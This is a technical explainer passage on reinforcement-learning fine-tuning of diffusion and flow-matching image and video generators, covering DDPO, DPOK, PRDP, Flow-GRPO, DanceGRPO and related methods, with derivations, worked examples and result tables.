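A policy gradient needs the log-probability of whatever the model produced. For a diffusion model, the probability of a finished image $x_0$ has to include every denoising trajectory that could have ended there:

$$p_\theta(x_0\mid c) = \int p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;dx_{1:T}$$

Nobody can compute this integral for a real image generator, but each factor $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$ is a Gaussian density, which is easy to calculate exactly. The first attempts to train on human feedback approximated the probability of the whole image. Reinforcement learning became practical when researchers treated each denoising step as a separate decision.

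### Weighting the ordinary training loss

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, took the first approach. They generated about 27,500 images with Stable Diffusion v1.5 from 2,700 simple prompts, such as "two blue dogs in the forest". Labellers marked each image as good or bad, depending on whether it matched the prompt, instead of comparing pairs. They approved 70% of the images from prompts that tested colour and 34% of those from prompts that tested counting. A small network on top of CLIP then learned to predict these marks.

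The researchers used this learned reward $r$ to weight the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[-r(x_0,c)\log p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\big]$$

The first term trains the model to imitate its own earlier images, with more weight on those that scored well. The second continues ordinary training on 625,000 captioned images from the web, which kept the results looking natural. Nine raters compared the fine-tuned model with the original on 120 prompts. For half of the fine-tuned model's samples, at least seven of the nine thought the fine-tuned model's image fit the prompt better. Image quality got slightly worse. Lee and colleagues expected that RLHF might do better, because it generates new images during training, but they left it for later work because RLHF usually needs a lot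 of tuning.

Their reward-weighted loss only approximates reward maximisation, partly because the training images come from the original model. Suppose that model is equally likely to produce two images, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.3. The first image gets three times the weight of the second, so a perfect fit gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The expected reward rises from 0.60 to 0.75 and then stops, although always producing the better image would earn 0.90. Sampling from the updated model and training again would raise the better image's probability to 0.90.

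The other problem is that nobody can compute $\log p_\theta(x_0\mid c)$. Training instead uses the usual squared error in the estimated noise, which comes from a bound on the log-probability. If the log-probabilities were exact and the weights were proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, a perfect fit would be the optimal KL-penalised policy, as it is for language models. Black and colleagues point out that this justification no longer holds when the squared error is used.

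### Denoising as a series of decisions

Black and colleagues called their alternative denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO). It describes the sampler as a decision process with four parts:

- The state is the prompt $c$, the step number $t$ and the partly denoised image $x_t$.
- The action is the next, slightly less noisy image $x_{t-1}$, which the sampler draws from the Gaussian $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$.
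- The transition involves no further chance, because the chosen $x_{t-1}$ simply becomes part of the next state.
- The reward is $r(x_0,c)$ after the last step and zero after every other step.

An image that takes 50 denoising steps is then like a response of 50 tokens, except that each "token" is an entire noisy image. The expected reward over finished images equals the expected reward over trajectories, since each trajectory ends in one image. The identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$ therefore applies to the trajectory's probability, which is a product of known factors. Its logarithm is a sum, and the starting noise drops out because it doesn't depend on $\theta$:

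$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right]$$

This is the score-function version of DDPO. An average over many sampled trajectories replaces the integral. For a Gaussian step, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is $(x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta)/\sigma_t^2$. Training therefore moves the mean at every step towards the sampled $x_{t-1}$ if the finished image scores better than expected, and away from it if the image scores worse.

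That formula allows only one update per batch. To take several, Black and colleagues multiply each term by a probability ratio, as in PPO:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

The ratio in this importance-sampling version corrects for the changed probability of a step but not for the changed probability of reaching $x_t$, so the estimate is reliable only while the new model stays close to the old one. DDPO uses PPO's clipping to keep the two models close.

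### Why the clip range is so small

Take one step in one dimension. The old mean is 0.50, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the sampler drew 0.60. An update then moves the mean to 0.52. The normalising constants cancel, which leaves

$$\rho = \exp\!\left(\frac{(0.60-0.50)^2-(0.60-0.52)^2}{2\times 0.1^2}\right) = e^{0.18}\approx 1.20$$

Moving the mean by a fifth of a standard deviation made the sampled value about 20% more likely. If the advantage is positive, the usual clip range for language models, 0.2, would stop the update at about this point.

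Black and colleagues and *DPOK* both use a clip range of 0.0001, two thousand times smaller. Neither paper explains why, but the reason is probably the size of the images. The latent that Stable Diffusion denoises for a 512 × 512 picture contains 16,384 numbers, each with its own noise, and their contributions to the log-ratio add up. If every number contributed as much as in the example, the total would be about 2,950, and the ratio would be $e^{2950}$, which is far too large for a computer's ordinary number formats. In practice many contributions have opposite signs and partly cancel, but the total can still be very large.

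Black's public PyTorch code avoids such values by averaging the log-probability over all the numbers in the latent instead of summing it, which divides the log-ratio by 16,384. A clip range of 0.2 would then allow a total log-ratio of nearly 3,000, so clipping would almost never take effect. A range of 0.0001 allows about 1.6, so the full probability of a step can rise roughly fivefold before it is clipped. Language models don't need this averaging for a token's ratio, because each token is a single choice.

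Instead of using a value network, DDPO normalises rewards with a running mean and standard deviation for each prompt. It also trains the noise estimate after classifier-free guidance, because the sampler uses the guided estimate. When the researchers trained only the conditional estimate in an experiment with reward-weighted training, performance deteriorated after the first round. They suspected that each update left the guidance strength badly matched to the new model.

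### What DDPO achieved

Most of Black and colleagues' rewards did not come from people. In the main experiments, two rewards were based on an image's file size after JPEG compression, one higher for smaller files and the other higher for larger files. The third was the LAION aesthetics predictor, a linear layer on top of CLIP fitted to 176,000 human ratings of images on a scale from 1 to 10. Training on it counts as RLHF, but the raters scored images individually rather than comparing pairs, and the predictor does not use the prompt.

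The fourth reward used LLaVA, an open vision-language model, instead of human judges. LLaVA described each generated image, and the program BERTScore then measured how much of the prompt's meaning the description contained. For the prompt "a bear washing dishes", an image scores well if LLaVA describes it as a bear washing dishes.

All the main experiments fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on narrow sets of prompts. The file-size tasks used the names of 398 animals, and the aesthetic task used 45. The prompts for the LLaVA reward combined the same 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes.

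The researchers mainly compared DDPO with reward-weighted training, which they strengthened by repeating it for many rounds with 10,000 new images in each. One version of reward-weighted training weighted images by an exponential of the reward, and another kept only the top 10%. For the same number of scored images, DDPO produced clearly higher rewards on both file-size tasks and on aesthetics. DDPO's importance-sampling version did slightly better than its score-function version, probably because it made four updates per batch instead of one.

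DDPO also collected new images more often, in batches of 256, which might have explained its advantage. To check this, the researchers varied how often reward-weighted training sampled new images. More frequent sampling helped up to a point and then made the results worse, and the method didn't reach DDPO's final reward at any setting. So the policy gradient itself seems to have contributed to DDPO's advantage.

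An alternative to fine-tuning is to steer the sampler with the gradient of the aesthetic predictor. For the prompt "wolf", this raised the average aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.14, while DDPO reached 6.63 after scoring 20,000 images. Steering took almost two minutes per image, compared with four seconds for the fine-tuned model. The comparison used 50 images for a single prompt, so it is only a rough guide.

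Training with the LLaVA reward made images fit their prompts much better. The original model had never succeeded at some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Training on that prompt alone would probably not have helped, because all the model's attempts would have scored about equally badly. Training on easier prompts at the same time seems to have helped it with the harder ones. Nearly all the images also became more like cartoons, although the reward was not designed to encourage this. Black and colleagues suggest that this happened because animals doing human activities are more often drawn than photographed, or because LLaVA recognises simple drawings more easily.

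The improvements carried over to prompts outside the training set. Training on 45 animals also raised the aesthetic score for 38 other animals and, to a lesser degree, for 50 everyday objects such as toasters and chairs. A model trained with the LLaVA reward could draw a duck taking an exam, an activity that was not in its training prompts. Users type far more varied prompts than these, and the researchers acknowledge that nearly everything they tested involved animals. They also used no KL penalty, and chose their example images from the last saved model before quality began to decline.

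### A KL penalty for denoising

*DPOK*, which researchers at Google and several universities developed independently at about the same time, uses the same decision process but adds a KL penalty. Ideally, this would compare the finished images of the fine-tuned model with those of the original, but that comparison involves the same impossible integral. DPOK instead adds up the divergences between the two models at each step, which gives an upper bound:

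$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid c)\big)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{\|\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right]$$

The right-hand side is the divergence between whole trajectories, which splits into one term per step. It is at least as large as the divergence between images, because two models can produce the same images through different intermediate steps. The penalty can therefore also discourage harmless changes to those steps. To save computing time, DPOK omits the part of the penalty's gradient that captures how early steps affect the divergence at later ones. DPOK reports that training worked well without this part.

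DPOK's reward came from ImageReward, the reward model trained on people's rankings of images, so all of DPOK's training used human preferences. In the main experiments, the researchers trained a separate version of Stable Diffusion v1.5 for each of four short prompts, which asked for a green rabbit, a dog on the moon, a cat together with a dog, and four wolves in a park. They compared each version with one fine-tuned by a reward-weighted loss. Both methods used 20,000 images per prompt and a form of KL penalty, but the reward-weighted method used only images from the original model.

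Eight people compared sets of images from reinforcement learning and reward-weighted training, and on average preferred the reinforcement-learning images for both fit to the prompt and image quality. Reward-weighted training often produced over-saturated colours. In a separate test on the rabbit prompt, reinforcement learning without the KL penalty could also produce over-saturated colours, along with unnatural shapes. Adding the penalty to reinforcement learning gave both a high reward and a high aesthetic score. In reward-weighted training, the penalty improved the look of the images but generally lowered the reward.

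Training on one prompt can correct a specific mistake. Given the prompt "four roses", the original model tended to produce pictures related to Four Roses whiskey. After fine-tuning, it produced pictures of flowers, and the average ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12. But training a separate model for every prompt is impractical for someone running an image generator.

The researchers therefore also trained one model on 104 prompts from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and another on 183 prompts from DrawBench, a set of test prompts for image generators. The average ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55 on the MS-COCO prompts and from 0.13 to 0.58 on the DrawBench prompts, and the aesthetic score rose slightly on both. These runs used a value network, which had raised the reward for the moon prompt from 0.86 to 1.51. They needed 50,000 images and a KL penalty ten times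 weaker. The models were scored on the prompts they were trained on, so the results don't show how well the improvement generalised.

Black and colleagues compared DDPO with DPOK by training one model with DDPO on all four prompts. Without a KL penalty, the model beat DPOK's published results on every prompt, by both ImageReward and aesthetic score. But the two teams used different training settings, and the model's aesthetic score for the wolves prompt began to fall within 25,000 scored images. The result shows that a short run can reach a high reward without a KL penalty, but it doesn't show what would happen in a long run.

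### From hundreds of prompts to millions

DDPO's per-prompt running averages work if each prompt comes up many times, but with a million prompts, most would appear once or not at all. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) instead normalised each reward across the whole batch, regardless of prompt, by subtracting the batch's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation of its rewards.

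This makes the advantages less precise. Suppose a batch contains two images for an easy prompt, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, and two for a hard one, with rewards of −0.2 and −0.4. The batch average is 0.3, so training makes both easy images more likely and both hard ones less likely, even though one image in each pair is better than the other. Over many batches these effects should largely average out, but the gradient is noisier than with a separate baseline for each prompt. Zhang and colleagues had enough computing power for large batches, with 2,048 images per round on 128 graphics processors.

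They also mixed ordinary training on 12 million captioned images into the reinforcement learning, as Ouyang and colleagues had done with text for InstructGPT. Without this, images developed grainy artefacts and looked less realistic. The rest of the algorithm was close to DDPO, including the clip range of 0.0001. However, each round updated the model on only five of the 50 steps, chosen at random.

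The main experiment fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2 using ImageReward as the reward, on about 1.5 million prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts typed by real users. Training converged in around 1,000 rounds, or about 12 hours. Raters preferred the resulting images to the original model's 80.3% of the time.

The researchers also trained the same generator with four other methods. Reward-weighted training used images from the original model. RAFT repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own highest-scoring images. ReFL and DRaFT pass the reward's gradient into the generator, which requires a differentiable reward. The table gives the average ImageReward scores on DiffusionDB prompts held out from training and on PartiPrompts, a varied set of difficult prompts. The last column ranks the methods by human preference.

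| Method | Training time | ImageReward, DiffusionDB | ImageReward, PartiPrompts | Human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion v2 | none | 0.170 | 0.414 | not ranked |
| Policy gradient | 12.1 hours | 0.845 | 0.731 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted training | 33.8 hours | 0.438 | 0.624 | 2 |
| DRaFT | 8.4 hours | 0.818 | 0.632 | 3 |
| ReFL | 6.9 hours | 1.290 | 0.832 | 4 |
| RAFT | 5.5 hours, then diverged | 0.338 | 0.504 | 5 |

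RAFT was the only method that became unstable. ReFL had by far the highest ImageReward score but came fourth with human raters, because it had learned to fill images with excessive detail and noise, which the reward model scored highly. Reward-weighted training did better with human raters than its modest scores suggest, but took nearly three times as long as the policy gradient. The comparison left out DDPO and DPOK, so it does not show how much the changes to DDPO helped.

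### Rewards for a whole set of images

Zhang and colleagues also trained on a reward that no single image could earn. Stable Diffusion tends to draw people with light skin, especially in occupations such as dentist or judge. To reduce this bias, the researchers generated 16 images for each prompt and used an automatic classifier to sort them into four skin-tone categories. If $\hat p_a$ is the share of images in category $a$, the reward is

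$$r = -\sqrt{\sum_{a=1}^{4}\left(\hat p_a-\tfrac14\right)^2}$$

The researchers chose an even distribution of images across categories as the target, and a classifier measured how close the model came to it. This reward does not use human preferences. A set of 16 images receives the maximum reward of 0 if four are in each category, and about −0.87 if all are in one category. All the images in a set share the same reward because balance is a property of the whole set.

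On prompts for portraits of 100 occupations, training reduced the average imbalance (the reward without its minus sign) from 0.556 to 0.453. This is still far from balanced, since a set of 16 images split 10, 4, 1 and 1 scores 0.459. RAFT did nearly as well, at 0.464, but its images were over-saturated and less realistic.

A third reward used an object detector to check whether both objects in a prompt such as "an avocado near an apple" appeared in the image. For objects left out of training, the detection score rose from 0.102 to 0.231. The reward did not depend on whether the avocado was near the apple, so the result is evidence only about including objects.

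Training on ImageReward alone raised the average skin-tone imbalance across the test sets from 0.567 to 0.659. Training for skin-tone diversity alone reduced the ImageReward score from 0.273 to 0.093. Training on all three rewards together improved on the original model in every respect, with an ImageReward score of 0.701 and an imbalance of 0.499. A reward based on human preferences can therefore increase a bias that it was not designed to measure, and adding a reward that explicitly targets the bias can counteract this with a modest trade-off.

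### Predicting differences in reward

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, replaced the policy gradient with a regression problem. Their method, proximal reward difference prediction, starts from the same formula for the best KL-penalised policy that applies to language models. Applied to a whole denoising trajectory $\bar x$, it gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(\bar x\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\bar x\mid c)} = \frac{r(x_0,c)}{\beta}-\log Z(c)$$

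The constant $Z(c)$ is impossible to compute but is the same for every image with the same prompt. Subtracting the equation for one trajectory from the equation for another removes it. The researchers therefore generate pairs of images, $a$ and $b$, for a prompt and minimise

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\bar x^a\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\bar x^a\mid c)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\bar x^b\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\bar x^b\mid c)}-\frac{r(x_0^a,c)-r(x_0^b,c)}{\beta}\right)^2$$

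Suppose two images have rewards of 0.9 and 0.7, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The target is then 2, which means that the log-probability of the first trajectory, relative to the reference model, should have risen by 2 more than that of the second. If it has risen by only 0.5 more, the loss is $1.5^2 = 2.25$. Once the difference reaches 2, the loss is zero and this pair no longer changes the model. Deng and colleagues prove that a model that predicts every difference perfectly is the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective for trajectories.

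In early tests with the regression alone, the images soon turned into meaningless noise, probably because the updates were too large. The researchers borrowed clipping from PPO to limit the change in log-probability at each denoising step. They also kept generating new images from the current model. When they instead used a fixed set of 51,200 images from the original model, the final reward was no higher than the online version's after about 10 of its 100 rounds.

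On 45 animal prompts with Stable Diffusion v1.4, PRDP and DDPO performed about equally well. The average score from HPSv2, a reward model trained on human comparisons, was 0.286 before training, 0.340 after DDPO and 0.347 after PRDP. The researchers then used both methods to train on more than 100,000 prompts, with the same number of rounds and scored images for each method. The table shows the HPSv2 scores when HPSv2 was the training reward.

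| Model | Prompts from the training set | New prompts from Pick-a-Pic | New prompts for photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 0.269 | 0.267 | 0.275 |
| DDPO | 0.246 | 0.250 | 0.209 |
| PRDP | 0.318 | 0.305 | 0.316 |

Training with DDPO made the model worse, and it produced irrelevant images or even pure noise. Across two rewards and six sets of prompts, DDPO scored below the original model in 10 of 12 cases, while PRDP beat the original in all 12. Each run drew 64,000 prompts from a set of more than 100,000, with eight images for each, so a running average for a single prompt would have been based on very little data. The scores come from the reward models used to train PRDP, so they are weaker evidence of quality than Zhang and colleagues' human ratings.

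Deng and colleagues describe PRDP as the first method to train stably on more than 100,000 prompts with a reward that need not be differentiable. A month earlier, however, Zhang and colleagues had published their results from training on 1.5 million prompts with a policy gradient. Policy gradients can therefore work on large prompt sets, even though DDPO failed in the PRDP experiments. Zhang and colleagues used a different generator, batches four times as large, batch-wide normalisation and continued pretraining, and any of these might explain why their training stayed stable. Neither group compared its method with the other's, so it is unclear whether predicting reward differences works better than a policy gradient with those changes.

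## How was the method extended to flow-matching models and video?

DDPO makes denoising steps more or less likely, which requires a sampler that draws each step at random. Flow-matching models, which include Stable Diffusion 3, Flux and many recent video generators, normally use a deterministic sampler, so PPO and GRPO have no step probabilities from which to calculate their ratio. The model also explores very little, because its output for a given prompt varies only with the starting noise.

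Two groups published nearly the same solution in May 2025. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the deterministic equation with a stochastic one during training, then applied GRPO to groups of images or videos.

### Adding noise to a deterministic sampler

Simply adding noise at each step would make every state noisier than those the network was trained on for that time. The sampler needs a correction that keeps the marginal distribution $p_t(x)$, the overall distribution of partly denoised images at time $t$, the same as without the added noise.

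Liu and colleagues derived the correction by comparing how this distribution changes over time in the two processes. The first equation below describes the deterministic flow with velocity $v$, and the second a process with drift $f$ and noise of strength $\sigma_t$:

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial t} = -\nabla\cdot(v\,p_t), \qquad \frac{\partial p_t}{\partial t} = -\nabla\cdot(f\,p_t)+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla^2 p_t$$

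Because $\nabla^2 p_t = \nabla\cdot(p_t\nabla\log p_t)$, the two right-hand sides are equal if $f = v+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla\log p_t$. This process runs from data to noise. Generation runs the other way, and the standard rule for reversing such a process subtracts $\sigma_t^2\nabla\log p_t$ from the drift:

$$dx_t = \Big(v_\theta-\tfrac12\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla\log p_t\Big)\,dt+\sigma_t\,dw$$

The term $dw$ is the random part. The gradient $\nabla\log p_t$, called the score, points towards more probable images. A rectified flow needs no extra network to compute it, because it follows from the velocity: $\nabla\log p_t(x_t) = -\big(x_t+(1-t)v_\theta\big)/t$. The full equation is therefore

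$$dx_t = \left[v_\theta(x_t,t)+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v_\theta(x_t,t)\big)\right]dt+\sigma_t\,dw$$

and one step of size $\Delta$ towards the finished image is

$$x_{t-\Delta} = x_t-\Delta\left[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v_\theta\big)\right]+\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}\,z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

The expression $x_t+(1-t)v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise in $x_t$. As a correction, the sampler removes slightly more of this estimated noise than usual at each step, and it adds fresh noise in its place. For example, when $t=0.5$, $\sigma_t=0.7$ and $\Delta=0.1$, the next state should contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the noise estimate is exact, adding fresh noise gives 0.457 without the correction and 0.415 with it. The remaining error shrinks as the steps get smaller. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026),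 a survey of later work, prints the stochastic equation without the correction, and in that form it does not preserve the marginal distributions.

Each step is now a Gaussian with a known mean and variance, so its probability is as easy to calculate as in a diffusion model. The KL divergence from the reference model becomes a weighted squared difference between the two velocities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\Delta}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}+\frac{1}{\sigma_t}\right)^2\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-v_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t)\big\|^2$$

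Liu and colleagues set the amount of noise with $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ and tried several values of $a$. With $a=0.1$, the images in a group differed too little and the reward rose slowly. Learning was faster at 0.7, and 1.0 brought no further benefit. At values well above 1.0, the noise ruined the images, the reward fell to zero and training failed.

### Groups of images and shorter trajectories

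For each prompt, Flow-GRPO generates and scores 24 images. It uses the same group advantages and clipped objective as for language models, with a denoising step in place of a token.

Generating images takes most of the training time. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium normally uses 40 steps, but Liu and colleagues used only 10 during training and returned to 40 for testing. The 10-step images had blurred details and drifting colours. This did little harm, because GRPO only compares images within a group, and they were all equally rough. Training became more than four times as fast and reached the same final reward. Cutting to five steps did not reliably save more time and sometimes slowed learning.

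### What Flow-GRPO improved

Liu and colleagues trained separate models on three rewards, only one of which came from human preferences. The first used the object detector from the GenEval benchmark to check the number, colour and position of objects. If a prompt asks for four giraffes and the image shows three, the counting reward is 0.75. The second measured how many letters would have to change to correct the text on a sign, so "COFEE" for "COFFEE" scores 0.83. The third was PickScore, a reward model trained on web users' choices between images.

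The table shows each model's score on its own task, with and without a KL penalty. The last two columns give scores on DeQA, an automatic measure of distortions and other flaws, for a separate set of varied prompts. The original model scored 4.07 on DeQA.

| Training reward | Original model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty | DeQA, with KL | DeQA, without KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval checks | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4.01 | 2.77 |
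| Text accuracy | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 4.06 | 3.66 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 | 23.41 | 4.22 | 4.16 |

The GenEval gains were largest where the original model was weakest. Its score for relative position rose from 0.24 to 0.99 and its counting score from 0.50 to 0.95. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.84 overall, but it presumably had not trained on prompts from the test's templates or with the detector used for grading, as the Flow-GRPO model had. The researchers did remove the test prompts from the training set, including versions that only swapped the order of the objects.

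Other tests suggest that the model learned more than the templates. After training on 60 kinds of object, it scored 0.90 on 20 other kinds, up from 0.64. When it was trained to draw two, three or four objects, its score for drawing five or six rose from 0.13 to 0.48. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with quite different prompts, its score for two-dimensional positions rose from 0.285 to 0.545, but its score for texture fell slightly.

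The evidence about human preferences is weaker. If PickScore's scale is right, a gain of 1.59 means a person would choose the new image over the old one about 83% of the time. But no people judged the images, and a model trained on PickScore may produce images that score well but that people would not prefer. ImageReward, which was not a training reward in this experiment, also rose from 0.87 to 1.28 on the varied prompts. This provides some independent support, although the two reward models were trained on similar kinds of data.

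Without the KL penalty, training on PickScore kept the images attractive but made them converge on one style, and different starting noises gave almost identical pictures. The penalty prevented this. Stopping early would not have the same effect, because with the penalty the model still reached about the same reward and kept its quality, though training took longer.

Liu and colleagues also compared Flow-GRPO with other methods, keeping the group size the same and changing only the update rule. Flow-GRPO clearly outperformed DPO, reward-weighted training and fine-tuning on the best image in each group. DPO came second if its training images were regularly replaced with new ones.

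### DanceGRPO and video

Xue and colleagues at ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong applied the same stochastic equation to diffusion and flow-matching models. They wanted a method that would work for video and for large prompt sets, and always trained on more than 10,000 prompts. Their algorithm differs from Flow-GRPO in three ways. It has no KL penalty by default, because they saw little difference without it. It trains on a random 60% of the denoising steps. When there are several reward models, it normalises each reward within the group before adding them, so that a reward with a wide range does not outweigh the others.

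Every video in a group also starts from the same noise. With different starting noises, training on video was unstable and led to reward hacking. A likely reason is that when a video scores better because of its starting noise, which the policy didn't choose, training wrongly credits the steps that followed. Sharing the starting noise removes this error, but the videos in a group then differ only because of noise the sampler adds along the way.

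On Stable Diffusion v1.4, training with HPS-v2.1, a later version of the human preference score HPSv2, raised that score from 0.239 to 0.365. DDPO reached 0.297, ReFL 0.357 and an online version of DPO 0.241 in the researchers' own comparison. Results on Flux depended more on the choice of reward:

| Flux model | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
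| Trained on HPS-v2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| Trained on HPS-v2.1 and CLIP score | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

With the preference reward alone, images looked oily and matched their prompts less well. Adding the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its text, reduced the preference gain, but the model still improved on the original in all three columns. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, found a similar loss when they used DanceGRPO as a baseline, with Flux's GenEval score falling to 0.54.

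Xue and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo, an open text-to-video model from Tencent, on 480 × 480 clips with 64 GPUs. Training on still images alone had produced poor videos. They used VideoAlign's reward model to score visual quality and motion, but left out its third score, for fit to the prompt, because it was too unstable. The visual quality score rose from 4.51 to 7.03 and the motion quality score from 1.37 to 3.85.

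These gains are better described in absolute terms, as about 2.5 points each. Xue and colleagues report them as 56% and 181%, but the percentages mean little because the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every motion score would not change how the videos rank, but it would turn 181% into 39%.

They also trained SkyReels-I2V, which animates a supplied picture. They rewarded only motion, since the picture largely determines how the video looks. Artists consistently preferred the outputs after training for all three kinds of generator, in an evaluation that used 240 prompts for Flux and 200 for each video model. This is encouraging but not independent evidence, because the company chose the prompts.

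### Which step deserves the credit?

*Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that these methods give every denoising step of an image the same advantage. Early steps mostly settle the layout, and late ones add detail. If a prompt asks for two cats and an early step outlines three, the low final score makes the later steps less likely too, even if they render the fur perfectly. These errors should average out over enough images, but until then they slow learning.

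The survey by Liu, He and Li, which counts more than 200 papers building on Flow-GRPO, describes several remedies. DenseGRPO estimates how much each step improved the picture. From any intermediate state, a flow-matching model can jump straight to a guess at the finished image. In a rectified flow this is $\hat{x}_0(x_t) = x_t-t\,v_\theta(x_t,t)$. DenseGRPO scores the guesses before and after a step and uses the difference as that step's reward:

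$$\Delta r_t = r\big(\hat{x}_0(x_{t-\Delta}),c\big)-r\big(\hat{x}_0(x_t),c\big)$$

If the guesses score 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, the three steps between them receive rewards of +0.3, −0.1 and +0.3. These add up to the total improvement of 0.5, so the method redistributes the reward without adding any. The method is weakest at the start of the trajectory, where the guess is a blur unlike anything the reward model was trained on. DenseGRPO also adds more noise at steps where the reward changes most, to explore them more thoroughly.

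According to the survey, DenseGRPO reached a PickScore of 23.1, compared with 22.5 for Flow-GRPO. But Flow-GRPO's own paper reports 23.31, so the comparison must have used different settings and does not show that DenseGRPO beats a well-tuned Flow-GRPO.

Branching methods assign credit to individual steps by comparing images that share the same earlier steps. TreeGRPO generates part of a trajectory once and then splits it into several branches with different noise. If the finished images from one branch have an average reward of 0.8 and those from another average 0.6, the steps before the split cannot explain the difference. Averaging over several images in each branch reduces the effect of later steps, so most of the 0.2 difference comes from the noise at the split. Generating the shared steps only once also saves computing time. Liu, He and Li report that TreeGRPO trained 2.4 times as fast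 with no loss of quality, and that a more flexible version, BranchGRPO, took 55% less time than DanceGRPO and scored 16% higher on alignment.

A third approach, G²RPO, adds noise at a single randomly chosen step and makes all the others deterministic. If the images in a group also start from the same noise, every difference between them comes from that step. Differences in reward can then be attributed to that step, but the images in each group vary less.

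### Training on the forward process

DDPO, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO all train on the denoising steps that the sampler took, so they need a sampler with known step probabilities and a record of the whole trajectory. An alternative is to keep only the finished images, add noise to them as in pretraining, and use the reward to set how strongly the model learns from each one.

Xue, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Weighted Matching*, multiply the ordinary flow-matching loss for each generated image by its advantage $A$:

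$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[A(x_0,c)\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-(\epsilon-x_0)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Training makes the network more likely to reproduce images with a positive advantage and less likely to reproduce those with a negative one. This resembles the reward-weighted training that Black and colleagues found inferior to DDPO, but here the weights can be negative and the images always come from a recent version of the model.

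The case for this loss rests on a comparison with DDPO. When DDPO raises the probability of a denoising step, it trains the network to predict the slightly less noisy state $x_{t-\Delta}$, whereas pretraining trains it to predict the clean image. Xue, Ge and colleagues proved that both targets are correct on average but that the noisy one varies more. For example, in a rectified flow at $t=0.5$, the clean image gives a target with a variance of 4 for each number in the latent. The less noisy state gives a variance of 7.2 with steps of 0.1, and about 22 with steps of 0.025. When the researchers pretrained small image models on noisy targets, the models learned more slowly.

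Their proof assumes an idealised sampler without errors from finite steps, and about twice as much noise as Flow-GRPO uses. In practice, they report matching Flow-GRPO's PickScore on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using about 35 times less compute, and its text accuracy using 19 times less. On Flux, the speed-ups were 6.8 and 8.5 times. The paper gives two different speed-ups for GenEval, 8 and 16.5 times, and the final score was 0.98 against Flow-GRPO's 0.95.

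*DiffusionNFT* (2025) also trains on noised versions of finished images but handles bad images differently. It converts each reward into a number $q$ between 0 and 1 and minimises

$$q\,\big\|v^{+}-(\epsilon-x_0)\big\|^2+(1-q)\,\big\|v^{-}-(\epsilon-x_0)\big\|^2,\qquad v^{\pm}=v_{\text{old}}\pm b\,(v_\theta-v_{\text{old}})$$

Here $v_{\text{old}}$ is the velocity of the model that generated the images, and $b$ is a constant. For a good image, $q$ is near 1 and the new velocity moves towards the velocity that leads to that image. For a bad image, the loss fits $v^-$, which reverses the change from $v_{\text{old}}$, so the new velocity moves the opposite way. At $q=0.5$ the two effects initially cancel.

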